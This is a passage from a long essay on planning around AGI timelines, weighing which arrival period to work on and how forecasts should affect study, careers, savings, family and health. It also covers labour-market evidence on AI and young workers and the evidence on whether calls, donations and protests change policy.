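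The authors have doubts about their estimates. They call the work a rough research note, and they had expected the future to look best on the longest timelines. They say a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have ranked the earliest date first. The estimates are therefore weak evidence for aiming at 2035. The note is more useful as a warning against counting only how much risk one can remove. It is also eleven months old, so its early scenario now leaves about a year, and the condition "can start at once" excludes more people than it did in January.

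### Optimists, pessimists and the same forecast

The choice of period also depends on how dangerous one thinks AGI would be. Suppose AGI has a 30% chance of coming before 2030, with a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does and a 5% chance if it comes later. The total risk of catastrophe is 0.3 × 30% + 0.7 × 5%, or 12.5%, and 72% of it comes from early arrival. Delaney calls working on early-arrival scenarios "firefighting".

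A pessimist might think humanity has a 2% chance of surviving an early AGI and a 20% chance of surviving a late one. On her figures, AGI comes late in about 96% of the futures in which people survive. She may want to improve the odds of surviving a late arrival, because she thinks an early one is close to hopeless. Neither calculation settles which scenario to work on, since most of the danger could lie in a period when nobody can do much about it.

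Delaney adds that switching from plans for short timelines to plans for long ones is easier than the reverse, because if 2030 passes without AGI, there is time to make new plans. The exception is work that has to happen in sequence, such as building a movement, which people can't rush at the end. He finds the reasons for acting on short timelines slightly stronger overall, and suggests planning around the date by which one thinks AGI has a 30% chance of arriving.

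### How quickly different work pays off

A policy adviser inside an AI company may be able to influence next month's release, while a new recruit to AI safety may need years to contribute anything. Delaney thinks US government policy matters on almost any timeline, but Chinese policy matters more on longer ones. He also thinks longer timelines suit people building career capital (skills, reputation and contacts they can use later).

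Campos was more doubtful about governments and gave a 70% chance that national policy would have no strong positive effect if AGI came before 2030, because campaigners would first have to win over the public. One commenter expected governments to involve themselves in any technology as powerful as AI, which he compared to cyber weapons that private firms largely build but states fund and direct.

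A reader of Delaney's essay suggested a table with kinds of work as rows and arrival dates as columns. The one below uses illustrative scores for a year of each kind of work. The last three columns give the expected value of that year under different probabilities for the three arrival periods.

| Work | Before 2030 | 2030 to 2035 | After 2035 | At 30, 30, 40% | At 50, 30, 20% | At 10, 30, 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
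| Policy inside an AI company | 2 | 1 | 0.3 | 1.02 | 1.36 | 0.68 |
| National policy | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.15 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| Training new people | 0.2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.11 | 0.85 | 1.37 |
| Building career capital | 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.06 | 0.76 | 1.36 |

On these scores, national policy is a robust option, equally good under all three sets of probabilities. If Campos is right that national policy's early score should be 0.3, the option's value at 30, 30 and 40% falls to 0.94, the lowest of the four. Otherwise, the scores in that column are close enough that the choice should depend on personal ability. Someone who is 20% better at company policy than at national policy should work for the company.

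### One person's plan and a community's

Under the rule, one person should put all her effort where the product is highest, because she does too little of the total work to change anyone's leverage. But a community of thousands is large enough to change it. If everyone moved to the early scenarios, they would soon run out of their best ideas there, and nobody would be preparing for a late arrival.

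Cotton-Barratt's assumption about doubling gives a simple way to divide the effort. Suppose a community now spreads its people equally over the three periods in the first table, and the leverage figures describe that situation. The best division is then proportional to the products, with 28% of people working on arrival before 2030, 42% on 2030 to 2035, and 30% on later dates. If early leverage doubles, the shares become 44%, 33% and 23%, so only about a sixth of the community changes target, although the same news would completely change one person's target.

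Cotton-Barratt recommended a portfolio of separate efforts, with people specialising according to what they can do, over looking for one strategy that works well for every arrival date. Delaney thinks staff at leading AI companies and in important government posts should concentrate on very short timelines, and school students on longer ones, even if they all believe the same forecast.

Campos made a similar distinction when a commenter complained that his post treated timelines as single dates. He agreed that large funders should plan for the whole distribution and, despite his own short timelines, wanted some of them to support AI safety work in China. But he thought individuals and most organisations would find this too demanding, and would do better to choose a year by which to solve their part of the problem. This is reasonable for someone who knows that others are covering the remaining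 years, but if everyone chooses the same year, those years are left uncovered.

It is hard to tell whether the present balance is right, because nobody has a good count of who is working towards which date. Ord thinks the wider world does too little to prepare for early AGI, but that people already working on AI risk may be betting on it too heavily. As an example of what slow projects can achieve, he cites Giving What We Can, which he and MacAskill founded in 2009 to encourage people to donate much of their income. More than 10,000 people have since joined. Multiplier puts heavy weight on the years before 2029, but leaves open whether the field's present division of effort is far from the paper's own figures.

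Funders must also decide how much to spend now. In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) modelled them as a single group and tentatively concluded that they should spend at least 5% of their capital a year, and in some cases up to 35%. Funders were then spending at most 3%. In most cases, the best schedule did 5 to 15% better than spending only the interest, so following that simpler rule would have lost them fairly little.

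### When "soon" becomes a reason to race

One of Ord's readers defended work aimed at early AGI. Another objected that Anthropic and other companies had pushed the frontier forward after reasoning that AGI might be coming soon, so they should be at the frontier to make it safe.

A third reader thought this made no difference. In his view, companies that exist to build AGI will build it with or without a respectable justification, and their employees can't change that. The reply was that this is not entirely true, and that people still choose to work for or fund these companies because they hope to reduce the risk.

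The weakest part of the argument for joining the race is the assumption that the date is fixed. In the earlier example, the chance of early AGI was 30% and the total risk of catastrophe was 12.5%. Suppose a careful company enters the race and cuts the risk from early AGI from 30% to 28%, but the extra competition raises the chance of early arrival from 30% to 35%. The total risk rises to about 13% (0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 5%). To break even, the company would have to cut the risk from early AGI to about 26%.

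A company could argue that it would do better than that, or that its rivals would have moved just as fast without it. Either might be true, but a short timeline isn't evidence for either. If someone's work makes early AGI more dangerous, a higher chance of early AGI gives her a stronger reason to stop.

### Sprinting for a decade, or arriving too late

People who take short timelines seriously sometimes work at a pace they can keep up for only a year or two. Suppose that from January 2027 a researcher does 1.3 times her normal amount of work for two years, then burns out and manages only 0.6 times that amount. If AGI comes at the end of 2028, she has done 2.6 years' worth of normal work, compared with 2 at a steady pace. If it comes at the end of 2034, she has done 6.2 instead of 8. With a 30% chance of the early date and a 70% chance of the later one, the sprint is better only if the same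 work is more than seven times as valuable when AGI comes early. The multipliers in this section's examples are well below seven, and she could still speed up later if the evidence for an early arrival became much stronger.

The opposite mistake is to prepare for a role that opens too late. Someone who wants to shape the licensing of AI models might expect to be ready by 2030 because her degree takes two years. But if she then needs three years in junior posts before anyone asks her opinion, she will have no influence until 2032. She should estimate how long it will take to reach the first decision she could affect, and ask people already in the role how long it took them. She might get there faster by starting in a junior post now and studying part-time.

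Some kinds of preparation also keep their value better than others. Multiplier calls a master's degree fairly flexible, because its holder can use it in many situations if AGI hasn't arrived by 2029. Research aimed at a distant AGI is riskier, since the researcher has to guess what the technology will look like and who will build it.

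## Carrying on with your own life and work

Many people who take AGI forecasts seriously will still do nothing about AI, and will instead attend to their own work, family, money and health. There is a good case for this, even though to an observer they may look like people who never heard the forecasts.

Most people can do little to change how AI turns out. *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*, an essay from the end of 2024, assumed that AGI would probably arrive by the end of 2027 and listed who would matter if it did, including company leaders, safety researchers and the US government. It left out the wider AI safety community because the author doubted that outsiders without much money, standing or expertise would have much leverage. If people who already work on AI risk have little leverage, a nurse has even less. Even a tiny chance of preventing a catastrophe could be worth a great deal,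 but she would have to expect to do more good by pursuing it than by nursing, which she already knows how to do.

Ordinary plans are also the right ones if AGI comes late. The mixed forecast with weights of 40, 40 and 20 gives a 69% chance that AGI will not arrive by the end of 2028. Even an early AGI might change daily life slowly. A hospital, for example, would have to buy a new system, test it and decide who is responsible for its mistakes. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI* (2026). Nine in ten said AI had not affected employment at their firms in the past three years, and the executives expected it to cut employment by an average of 0.7% over the next three. They answered before most of this year's progress, so the true figure may be higher, but even a cut ten times as large would leave most people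 in work.

### Lewis on the atomic bomb

One argument for focusing on your own life doesn't depend on a forecast. C. S. Lewis, the novelist and Christian writer, made it about nuclear weapons in *On Living in an Atomic Age* (1948). He told readers to live as they would have when plague struck London almost every year, or as they already did with cancer and road accidents. He argued that they had always been certain to die, and that scientists had only added one more way. If the bomb came, he wanted people to be doing "sensible and human things", such as teaching, bathing the children or playing darts.

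Lewis then considered the reply that the bomb was different because it might end civilisation. He answered that civilisation will end anyway, since physics gives no reason to hope that life can last for ever. He compared nature to a sinking ship. Passengers who knew it was sinking would still care that the boiler might blow up, but they would be less frantic than passengers who had expected to reach port. He then argued that nature is not all that exists, and concluded that people should never put survival first, even the survival of their species.

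A commenter on an online copy of the essay accepted Lewis's opening but rejected the rest, because it matters a great deal whether humanity dies out thousands or millions of times sooner than it has to. The commenter is right. A child's death at five is no less terrible because she would have died at ninety. But Lewis's opening doesn't depend on the essay's physics or theology, and it is good advice for an evening when you can do nothing useful about the danger. It isn't an argument against arms control or AI regulation, and anyone who can reduce the danger has a strong reason to do so.

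### If everybody carried on

One objection to carrying on with your own life and work is that if everyone did so, nobody would deal with the shared problem. The usual reply is that the work can be divided. Suppose a town of 10,000 adults needs 50 of them to maintain its flood wall. The town will flood if they all keep to their ordinary jobs, but the hospital will have to close if they all go to work on the wall. The sensible rule is for the people best suited to the wall to work on it, while the others keep the town running and pay for the materials. A baker who stays in his bakery can follow this rule and want everyone else to follow it too.

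The rule fails if too few people turn up. Suppose 200 residents know how to repair the wall, but each has only a 20% chance of going because they assume the others will. On average 40 will turn up, ten short of what the town needs. People with the right skills ought therefore to check whether enough others are going before they rely on them. So a machine-learning engineer or an official who writes technology policy has less excuse than the baker for focusing on their own life and work. The baker may still owe the town something, such as a vote or a few hours a month.

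### What has happened to jobs so far

Most people expect AI to affect them first at work. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million US workers a month. They sort occupations by "exposure", roughly the share of tasks that AI could do or speed up. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds in the more exposed occupations fell by about 11%, while the number in less exposed ones grew by about 10%. The first group is therefore 19% smaller than it would be if it had kept pace with the second (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier, the gap was 15%.

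Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6%. Companies have mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing those they had. The declines are mainly in occupations where AI does tasks for people instead of helping people do them.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for a similar effect in US unemployment figures and did not find one. They concentrated on June to August, when new graduates look for work. Unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 did not spike in summer 2026 compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. The rate was 7.3%, higher than a year before but within the normal range, according to Reporter.gr's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη «σκοτώνει» θέσεις εργασίας για τους αποφοίτους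 πανεπιστημίων;*. When Fairlie and Wu also counted graduates who wanted a job but were not actively searching, the rate was nearly two percentage points higher but still had not risen significantly.

Both findings can be true. A graduate who hoped to be a programmer but took a job in a shop is missing from the exposed occupations in the payroll records, but she is not unemployed. A national household survey also includes few people of her age and education, so it could miss a modest rise in their unemployment.

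It is harder to say whether AI caused the gap. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the Harvard economist David Deming says that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT came out, and he suspects remote work. A New York Fed analysis also found that companies are less likely to hire new graduates for jobs that people can do from home. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* adds that unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, whose work is less exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap persists when they control for remote work, and that it kept widening long after interest rates peaked. They don't claim to have measured how much of the gap AI caused, and they concede that it shrinks when they control for education, looks smaller in national surveys and began partly before ChatGPT.

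Danish records are better evidence of whether AI is the cause, because they show which firms use it. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) compared employment at each firm that adopted AI in 2023 with the firm's earlier trend. By late 2025, adopters had fallen behind their trends by 11% more than other firms had. All of the difference came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time staff, which hired less but did not lay more people off. The effect was too small to show in national employment. Firms that adopt AI early may also differ from others in ways the records miss. Still, this study and the US payroll data together make it likely that AI has reduced junior hiring in some occupations, though nobody knows by how much.

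Evidence from the rest of Europe is also mixed. Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026) reports figures from Germany's ifo Institute. Full-time employment of 20- to 24-year-olds in highly exposed occupations has fallen by 14% since 2022, from about 279,000 to 239,000. Eurofound, an EU agency, studied all 27 member states up to 2025 and found no disproportionate effect on the young. Among newly hired young people, the share entering occupations that use AI heavily rose from 27.7% in 2019 to 30.3% in 2025.

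Older workers may also find it harder to change jobs than the employment figures suggest. IT-Online's *AI and employment* (2026) describes a study by the credit insurer Coface and a research observatory, which examined French job vacancies. Since ChatGPT's release, vacancies have grown more slowly in occupations exposed to AI than in others in the same sector. The gap is about as large for jobs requiring more than four years' experience as for those requiring less than one. The study does not show that AI is responsible. Still, an accountant with fifteen years' experience could be safe in her present job but have trouble finding another.

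Mass dismissals remain rare. OECD's *The employment impact of AI*, based on new surveys of employers and workers, finds no widespread displacement. Of the employers who use AI, 11% had cut staff in the past year and 39% had added staff, according to Kurir's *Mladi bez iskustva prvi na udaru*. Only 9% of those who cut staff gave AI as the main reason, which is about 1% of all the employers who use it. In the same survey, 12% of employers who do not use AI had also cut staff, according to Sostav's *ИИ пока не приводит к массовым увольнениям*.

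A smaller survey by the law firm Littler, reported in Hürriyet Daily News' *Eurozone workers see AI gains but fear job losses*, is more worrying. Of nearly 500 executives, lawyers and personnel managers in Europe, 28% reported job cuts linked to "actual or anticipated" use of AI, up from 13% in 2025. An employment law firm probably hears more than most about companies that are cutting staff. But when employers cut jobs because of anticipated use, their belief in short timelines can put people out of work before AI is able to replace them.

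### Study

Courses that take a long time to pay for themselves are most at risk from an early AGI. Suppose a two-year course starts in January 2027, costs 60,000 in fees and lost wages, and then raises the student's pay by 10,000 a year. It breaks even at the end of 2034. On the mixed forecast, AGI has about a 60% chance of arriving by then. If AGI always wiped out the extra pay, the course would have about a 40% chance of paying for itself. If AGI did so half the time, the chance would be about 70%. A one-year course starting at the same time, costing 15,000 and adding 5,000 a year, breaks even at the end of 2030. Its chances of paying for itself in the same two cases are about 57% and 78%.

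These figures leave out what the student would enjoy or learn, and what would happen if she didn't study. Someone without a nursing qualification can't work as a nurse before AGI, and possibly not after it. Expecting AGI early is a reason to look for a shorter or cheaper route to the same qualification, but rarely a reason to go without it.

A degree's subject matters as well as its length. *Graduating Into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026) measures a degree's exposure to AI by the jobs its recent graduates took and the tasks in those jobs. A student can do a rough version of this by asking a department where last year's graduates work, then asking a few of those employers how many juniors they hired this year. The answers will tell her more than the name of the degree, since one economics graduate may become a junior analyst at a bank and another a schoolteacher.

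### Choice of occupation

Choosing an occupation simply because it has the lowest exposure to AI would be a mistake. In the German figures, total employment grew by 1.8% in the most exposed occupations and fell by 6.4% in the least exposed, so someone who moved to one of the least exposed occupations in 2022 would have entered a shrinking part of the labour market.

When choosing a job, it helps to ask what employers do with AI in it. In US payroll data, employment of young workers fell in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, which people can learn from books. Experienced workers did best in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge, which people pick up by doing the work. Someone starting out in accounting might therefore prefer a small firm that sends trainees to meet clients over a large one that keeps them reconciling ledgers for two years. Many people also expect jobs that depend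 on trust and personal relationships to outlast others. This is plausible, but there is little data on it yet, and pay in those jobs could fall if other workers crowd into them.

The prospect of early AGI is a weak reason for someone in mid-career to resign. If vacancies are scarce at every level of experience, a person who leaves a secure job to get ahead of AI may wait a long time for another. She can learn most of what she needs while keeping her salary, by taking over tasks that AI does badly or studying in the evening. Freelancers have less protection, because clients can just stop hiring them. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a finding that freelance postings in writing and programming fell by about 21% between 2023 and 2025. A freelance translator has reason to look for a second source of income sooner than one on a permanent contract.

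### Savings

People who expect AGI within a decade often argue that they should save less. If AGI goes well, everyone will be so rich that today's savings will hardly matter, and if it goes badly, nobody will be alive to spend them. On this view, a couple in their thirties should take the big family holiday now.

A simple model shows how much difference this should make. Suppose a woman has one unit of income now and none later, and no interest to collect. She saves a share *s*, so she spends 1 − *s* now and *s* later. Her utility (how well off she is) is the logarithm of her spending, which means that a 1% rise in spending does her the same amount of good whether she is rich or poor. She cares about both periods equally, and *q* is the probability that her savings will still matter. She chooses *s* to make this as large as possible:

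*ln(1 − s) + q × ln(s)*

A little more spending now adds 1/(1 − *s*) per unit, and a little more saving adds *q*/*s*. The best choice is where the two are equal, which gives:

*s = q / (1 + q)*

| Probability that savings still matter | Best share to save | Cost of ignoring the risk and saving 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | None |
| 0.8 | 44% | As bad as losing 0.6% of her spending |
| 0.5 | 33% | As bad as losing 5.5% of her spending |

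Even odds that savings become useless cut saving by a third. A one in five chance cuts it by only a ninth, and someone who ignores that chance altogether loses almost nothing. (Real households have later income and save much less than half, so the proportions are a better guide than the levels.)

People can easily set *q* too low by treating it as the probability that AGI doesn't arrive. Savings lose their value only if AGI arrives *and* makes them useless. On the mixed forecast, AGI has a 74% chance of arriving by the end of 2040. If she thinks there is a 30% chance that its arrival would make savings useless, the chance of losing their value by then is about 22%, so *q* is 0.78 and she should save 44%.

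Some people would rather save more because an economy run by AI could multiply a stock market investment many times over. In this model, higher returns alone don't change how much she should save. If savings grow by a factor *R*, the second term becomes *q* × (ln *R* + ln *s*), and the ln *R* part doesn't depend on *s*. Each unit saved would grow more, but she would also be richer later and need each extra unit less. Some investors reply that a small stake held at the right moment could buy an enormous share of the future. That requires a world unequal enough to reward shareholders forever, yet one in which far richer people never push small shareholders aside.

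A better argument for saving is that AGI could take away her wage and leave prices, rent and property rights much as they are. Money would then matter *more* after AGI. Suppose that in ordinary times she expects a later income of half a unit. With no AGI in the picture, she should save 25%. Now add a 20% chance of AGI:

- If AGI makes savings useless, she should save about 17%.
- If AGI ends her later income but savings keep their value, she should save about 34%.

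The same probability of AGI can support opposite choices, so she needs a view on what AGI would do to her income more than she needs a better estimate of when it will arrive. Generous state benefits could make up for lost wages, but a country with no large AI companies to tax may struggle to afford them. Land may stay expensive even if most goods get cheap. If she can't tell which case is more likely, she has little reason to move far from 25%. Several months' spending in cash would help her in either case if she lost her job.

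### Debt, investments and bets

Borrowing to spend in the belief that money will soon be worthless is riskier than saving less. If AGI comes late, the borrower has to repay everything with interest. If it comes early and takes her job, but the legal system still enforces debts, she owes the same amount and has no wage. A mortgage is less risky, since she gets a home and would otherwise pay rent. The nurse who is considering one should ask how long she could keep up the payments without a salary, and whether the interest rate can rise. *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* advises people who hope to work on government AI projects to avoid debt, because it can count against them in security checks.

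The essay recommends investing with AGI in mind, though its author is unsure what money would be good for after superintelligence. Shares in AI companies could serve as insurance for someone whose job AI threatens, since they may rise as her wage falls. They add to the risk for an employee of an AI company, who could lose her salary and her savings in the same crash. Many broad funds hold a lot of these shares, so an ordinary saver may own more of them than she realises.

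Sceptics sometimes challenge people with short timelines to bet. Suppose a believer gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2029, and a sceptic offers her a $10,000 bet at even odds. Her expected gain is $2,000. But if she thinks money would be worth half as much to her after AGI, the chance of winning is worth $3,000 to her (0.6 × $10,000 × ½), while her expected loss is $4,000 (0.4 × $10,000). She can therefore refuse the bet without doubting her forecast. A later deadline would make the bet better for her. So would an arrangement in which the sceptic pays her immediately and collects a larger sum if AGI doesn't arrive in time, though this is close to a loan and has the same risks.

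### Children and family

In *Who Owns the Machines?*, Duncan (2026) describes a hospital worker who had a panic attack about AI and was no longer sure she should try to have children, since they might be born only to suffer and die. Duncan, a software engineer, thinks extinction from AI is about as unlikely as a planet-killing asteroid, but he reports that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance above one in ten within a decade.

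Even if the risk is one in ten, the child is far more likely to grow up than not. For most of history, parents had children who faced much worse odds of reaching adulthood. Whether a life with that risk is worth starting depends on values, and a more accurate date for AGI would not settle it. The date matters more for how parents save. A child born in 2027 will turn 18 in 2045, after AGI arrives on most of the forecasts above, so parents may prefer savings they can use for anything to a fund that pays only for university.

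Some people put off having children because they expect AI to transform fertility medicine by the late 2030s. If they are wrong, a woman of 27 who waits two years loses little, but a woman of 38 who waits for a treatment that doesn't exist yet could lose the chance to have a child. Even a treatment that AI discovered in 2030 would need trials before a clinic could offer it. For a woman of that age who wants a child and has a partner she trusts, an AGI forecast is a poor reason to wait.

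Spending time with elderly parents is a good choice whether or not AI greatly extends healthy life. They are the people most likely to die before they could benefit from such an advance, and without it they have few years left anyway.

### Health

Seat belts and blood-pressure tablets are still worthwhile if you expect AGI soon, unless you are very pessimistic about it and see little chance that it will lengthen your life. Take a 35-year-old who would normally expect to live another 45 years. Suppose she sees a 20% chance that AGI kills her in ten years, a 30% chance that medical advances let her live another 90 years, and a 50% chance of no change. Her expected remaining life is 0.2 × 10 + 0.3 × 90 + 0.5 × 45, or 51.5 years, so she would lose more expected years in a fatal motorcycle accident tomorrow than she would have without AGI. If she lowers the chance of medical advances to 10% and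 raises the chance of no change to 70%, the figure is 42.5 years, which is only slightly below the original 45.

Early arrival of AGI might change a few medical decisions. A patient with a stable condition could reasonably postpone an optional operation that would rule out later treatments, and someone whose doctor calls an injury permanent may take that to mean permanent with today's methods. Neither is a reason to delay treatment for a disease that is getting worse. *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* makes a similar point about overwork, saying that the habits people can keep up for three years are much the same as those they can keep up for ten.

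### Steps that are hard to take back

The essay's own history shows why people should be careful about relying on a single forecast. In February 2026 its author moved the median for AGI from the end of 2027 to the end of 2029. A reader who had turned down a three-year degree starting in 2025 could have finished it in 2028, with time to use it before the new date. By November, other forecasters were back at 2027. The author stands by the recommendations, including the advice to try for a goal directly instead of spending years preparing for it. That advice is safest where a failed attempt does little harm, as when someone applies for the job she wants before enrolling on a course to qualify for it.

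| Choice | Fairly easy to undo | Hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Study | Deferring a place; taking a year's leave | Borrowing heavily for a long course; leaving with no qualification |
| Occupation | An evening course; new duties in the same job | Resigning with nothing to go to; letting a professional licence lapse |
| Money | Saving less for a year | Cashing in a pension early; borrowing to spend |
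| Children | Waiting a year or two in one's twenties | Having a child; waiting until it may be too late |
| Health | Postponing an optional operation | Leaving a serious illness untreated |

Some of the steps in the last column are unavoidable, and having a child is a good decision for many people. Such a step becomes a warning sign when the only reason for it is one person's predicted date for AGI. A simple check is whether the decision would still look reasonable if AGI had not arrived five years after that date.

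The opposite error is to change nothing while one's own occupation is already changing. The signs of change are local, and national statistics may not show them for years. A translator might notice falling rates and extra correcting, an employer may stop replacing people who leave, or a team may take on no trainees. A bookkeeper who has seen several of these signs and still has the plan she made in 2022 is ignoring changes in her own work that she would need to respond to even if AGI never came.

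## Acting directly on how AI develops

Direct action on AI is work, donations, advocacy or protest meant to change how companies develop it or how governments control it. Elmore complains that people talk about timelines instead of taking such action. But someone who wants to act still has to find out what she could do and whether it is likely to work.

### Full-time work, money and pressure from inside

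80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to reduce risks from AI* tells readers that their career is their best opportunity to reduce the risk, and points them to jobs in technical research, policy and operations. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451*, from this autumn, advertises a new institute that hopes to hire 10 to 30 mathematicians by January to work on AI safety. It also reports that Coefficient Giving, a large charitable funder, is offering founders of safety organisations up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build on it. 80,000 Hours recommends election campaigns to many people because almost anyone can join one, though it warns of low pay, burnout and the chance that winning does harm.

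Nobody has a good measure of how much a year of safety research or policy work lowers the risk of catastrophe, so people have to use their judgement when choosing these jobs. Older career advice on the blog Cold Takes recommends building skills outside the field rather than rushing into a job that fits badly. Waiting is a bigger drawback now that AGI is possibly a year or two away, but a poor hire still takes up the time of the people who train and correct her.

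Money for AI safety is growing quickly, and according to 80,000 Hours the field is short of people to decide where it should go. A small gift to a well-known organisation may therefore add little. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten thinks small donors matter most to political candidates and partisan groups, which can't accept some kinds of institutional money. A donor with more to give could look for neglected work in *ai safety landscape and strategic gap*, a survey by Dickens of 34 areas and 77 organisations. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who advises a large fund, suggests matching the amount of research to the size of the gift, and writes in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (2025) that people giving small amounts shouldn't pass up a good option in search of a perfect one.

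Employees of AI companies have information that outsiders lack, and their employers would struggle to replace many of them at once. Alexander mentions two new attempts to organise them, a cross-company Coalition of Concerned AI Staff and a labour union focused on safety. Joining can be risky. Post summaries in 80,000 Hours' *Archive* (2026) accuse OpenAI of firing three people who were trying to make sure its models could still be monitored, and AI companies of adding clauses that gag their staff.

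Outsiders can also go to court. In the Los Angeles Times' *To defeat the AI oligarchs, follow the artists* (2026), a novelist describes suing Anthropic for pirating books and winning what she calls the largest copyright recovery in history. Her case had a clear opponent and a judge who could grant what she asked. But it did little to slow AI. The court ruled that Anthropic could train its models on books it had acquired legally, according to Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026).

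### Seven projects for people who can't change jobs

Most people can't take any of these jobs. Wiblin (2026) lists seven projects for them in *Feel powerless about AI risk?* and recommends choosing one and starting that week. The first three are to tell friends, family and colleagues about your concerns, to be outspoken on social media, and to write to, call and visit your elected representatives. He suggests looking out for people who are just starting to worry and sending them something informative, or explaining your views in a group chat where people trust your judgement. He thinks this matters outside the US and China too, since a smaller country that declared a national emergency over AI might lead others to take the danger seriously.

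Wiblin's argument depends on claims about public opinion. He says large majorities in the US, Europe and Australia already want AI to be developed more carefully but don't yet consider the issue extremely important. If it became one of the top two or three priorities in the US, he thinks the government could stop the race to superintelligence fairly easily, because only a few thousand people know how to pursue it and they need tens of billions of dollars' worth of machines from a handful of factories.

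American polls support the claim about majorities. In an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). About eight in ten thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, compared with slightly under half for competing with China.

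Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reports a similar majority in a 2023 poll, in which 72% of voters wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up. The polls' questions differ too much to show a trend, but Americans have wanted slower development for at least three years, and Congress has not passed a law to bring it about. Wiblin is therefore probably right that agreement without urgency achieves little. He doesn't discuss the fact that voters also disagree about who should oversee AI. In a December 2025 poll described in Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, eight in ten voters wanted a careful approach, but 28% thought the industry should oversee AI, 26% the states and 24% Congress. Voters who trust companies to regulate themselves have no reason to press their senators for a law.

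His claim that conversation can create the missing urgency is less well supported. Attitudes have changed as more people have spoken up, but in the same months AI systems were breaking into companies' computers, which gave people more to speak about. Still, a conversation takes very little effort, and if it leads one well-qualified friend to take a job in AI safety, it may achieve more than years of posting.

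The case for posting is that officials and journalists judge opinion partly by what they see online. Wiblin says somebody is paying for large numbers of fake accounts that oppose regulation, though he doesn't know who. Ordinary people who post their real views could correct the false impression these accounts create.

### What happens when constituents call

The best evidence on contacting legislators comes from experiments in US states. *Call Your Legislator* (Bergan and Cole, 2015) studied a campaign for a Michigan bill against school bullying, in which randomly chosen state legislators got calls from constituents. The calls raised the probability that a legislator would vote for the bill by about 12 percentage points. The random choice matters because campaigners normally call legislators they think they can win over, who might have voted for the bill anyway.

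In *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, Butler and Nickerson (2011) polled people in New Mexico about a spending proposal and sent a random half of the legislators the results from their districts. Those who received the results were more likely to vote as their constituents wanted. But Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, in *The Limits of Lobbying*, report no effect from four field experiments with lobbyists in two state legislatures.

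A campaign on AI should probably expect an effect smaller than 12 points in Congress, because no rich industry opposed action on school bullying, and state legislators hear from far fewer people than senators do. The 12 points are also the combined effect of many calls to one legislator, so a single caller accounts for only a small part of them.

Surveys of congressional staff are more encouraging but weaker as evidence, because staff report what they think influences their employers. cmarmitage's *Do Your Phone Calls and Emails Matter?* summarises several by the Congressional Management Foundation. In 2015, 94% of staff said a visit from a constituent would have at least some influence on an undecided lawmaker. Personal stories seem to be scarce, as 79% of staff said they would find one helpful but only 18% often received one. The post claims that 50 calls in a day will get an office's senior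 staff involved, but gives no evidence for the number.

Something similar seems to have happened with state laws on AI. Branch and Beller (2025), in *Buried in Congress's Budget Bill is a Push to Halt AI Oversight*, say that many state lawmakers acted after constituents described being harmed by AI products. A nurse whose hospital has started using AI to set staffing levels could send her state legislator a one-page account of any harm this has caused, which would probably count for more than a form letter about extinction.

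### What protest has changed elsewhere

Protests are harder to study, because large ones happen where people already agree with the protesters. In *Do Political Protests Matter?*, Madestam, Shoag and colleagues (2013) used the weather to separate the effect of protests from that of existing opinion. On 15 April 2009, the Tea Party, a conservative movement against taxes and public spending, held rallies across the US. Rain kept people at home in some places, and whether it rained that day had nothing to do with local politics. Places that stayed dry had larger rallies and gave Republicans more votes in the 2010 elections. The gain in votes was larger than the number of extra protesters, so the rallies must have affected people who didn't attend. Members of Congress from the dry districts also voted more conservatively.

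Which side gains from a protest can depend on whether it is violent. In *Agenda Seeding*, Wasow (2020) examined Black-led protests in the US between 1960 and 1972. Support for Democratic presidential candidates rose by 1.6 to 2.5% in counties near nonviolent protests. Violent protests probably moved between 1.5 and 7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans in 1968, enough to change the result of that election.

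Both studies measured effects on elections, and the next US federal elections are in November 2028. The early view above gives AGI at least a 60% chance of arriving before the winners take office in January 2029. On that timeline, a march in 2027 can help only if it worries politicians already in office. It would also have to work on an issue that divides voters less clearly along party lines than taxes or civil rights did. About three-quarters of Democrats in the Associated Press poll thought AI was developing too fast, but so did about half of Republicans.

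Campaigners in London held a March Against AI Extinction in November. In the US, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which opposes the development of superintelligence, is collecting names for a march on Washington that it will hold only if 100,000 people sign up. The pledge suits people who would join a large march but think a small one would be useless. People joining PauseAI must choose between its global and American organisations, which Alexander says recently split after a bitter dispute.

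### What moved companies and governments in 2026

In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Their only request was that the US government support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down immediately.

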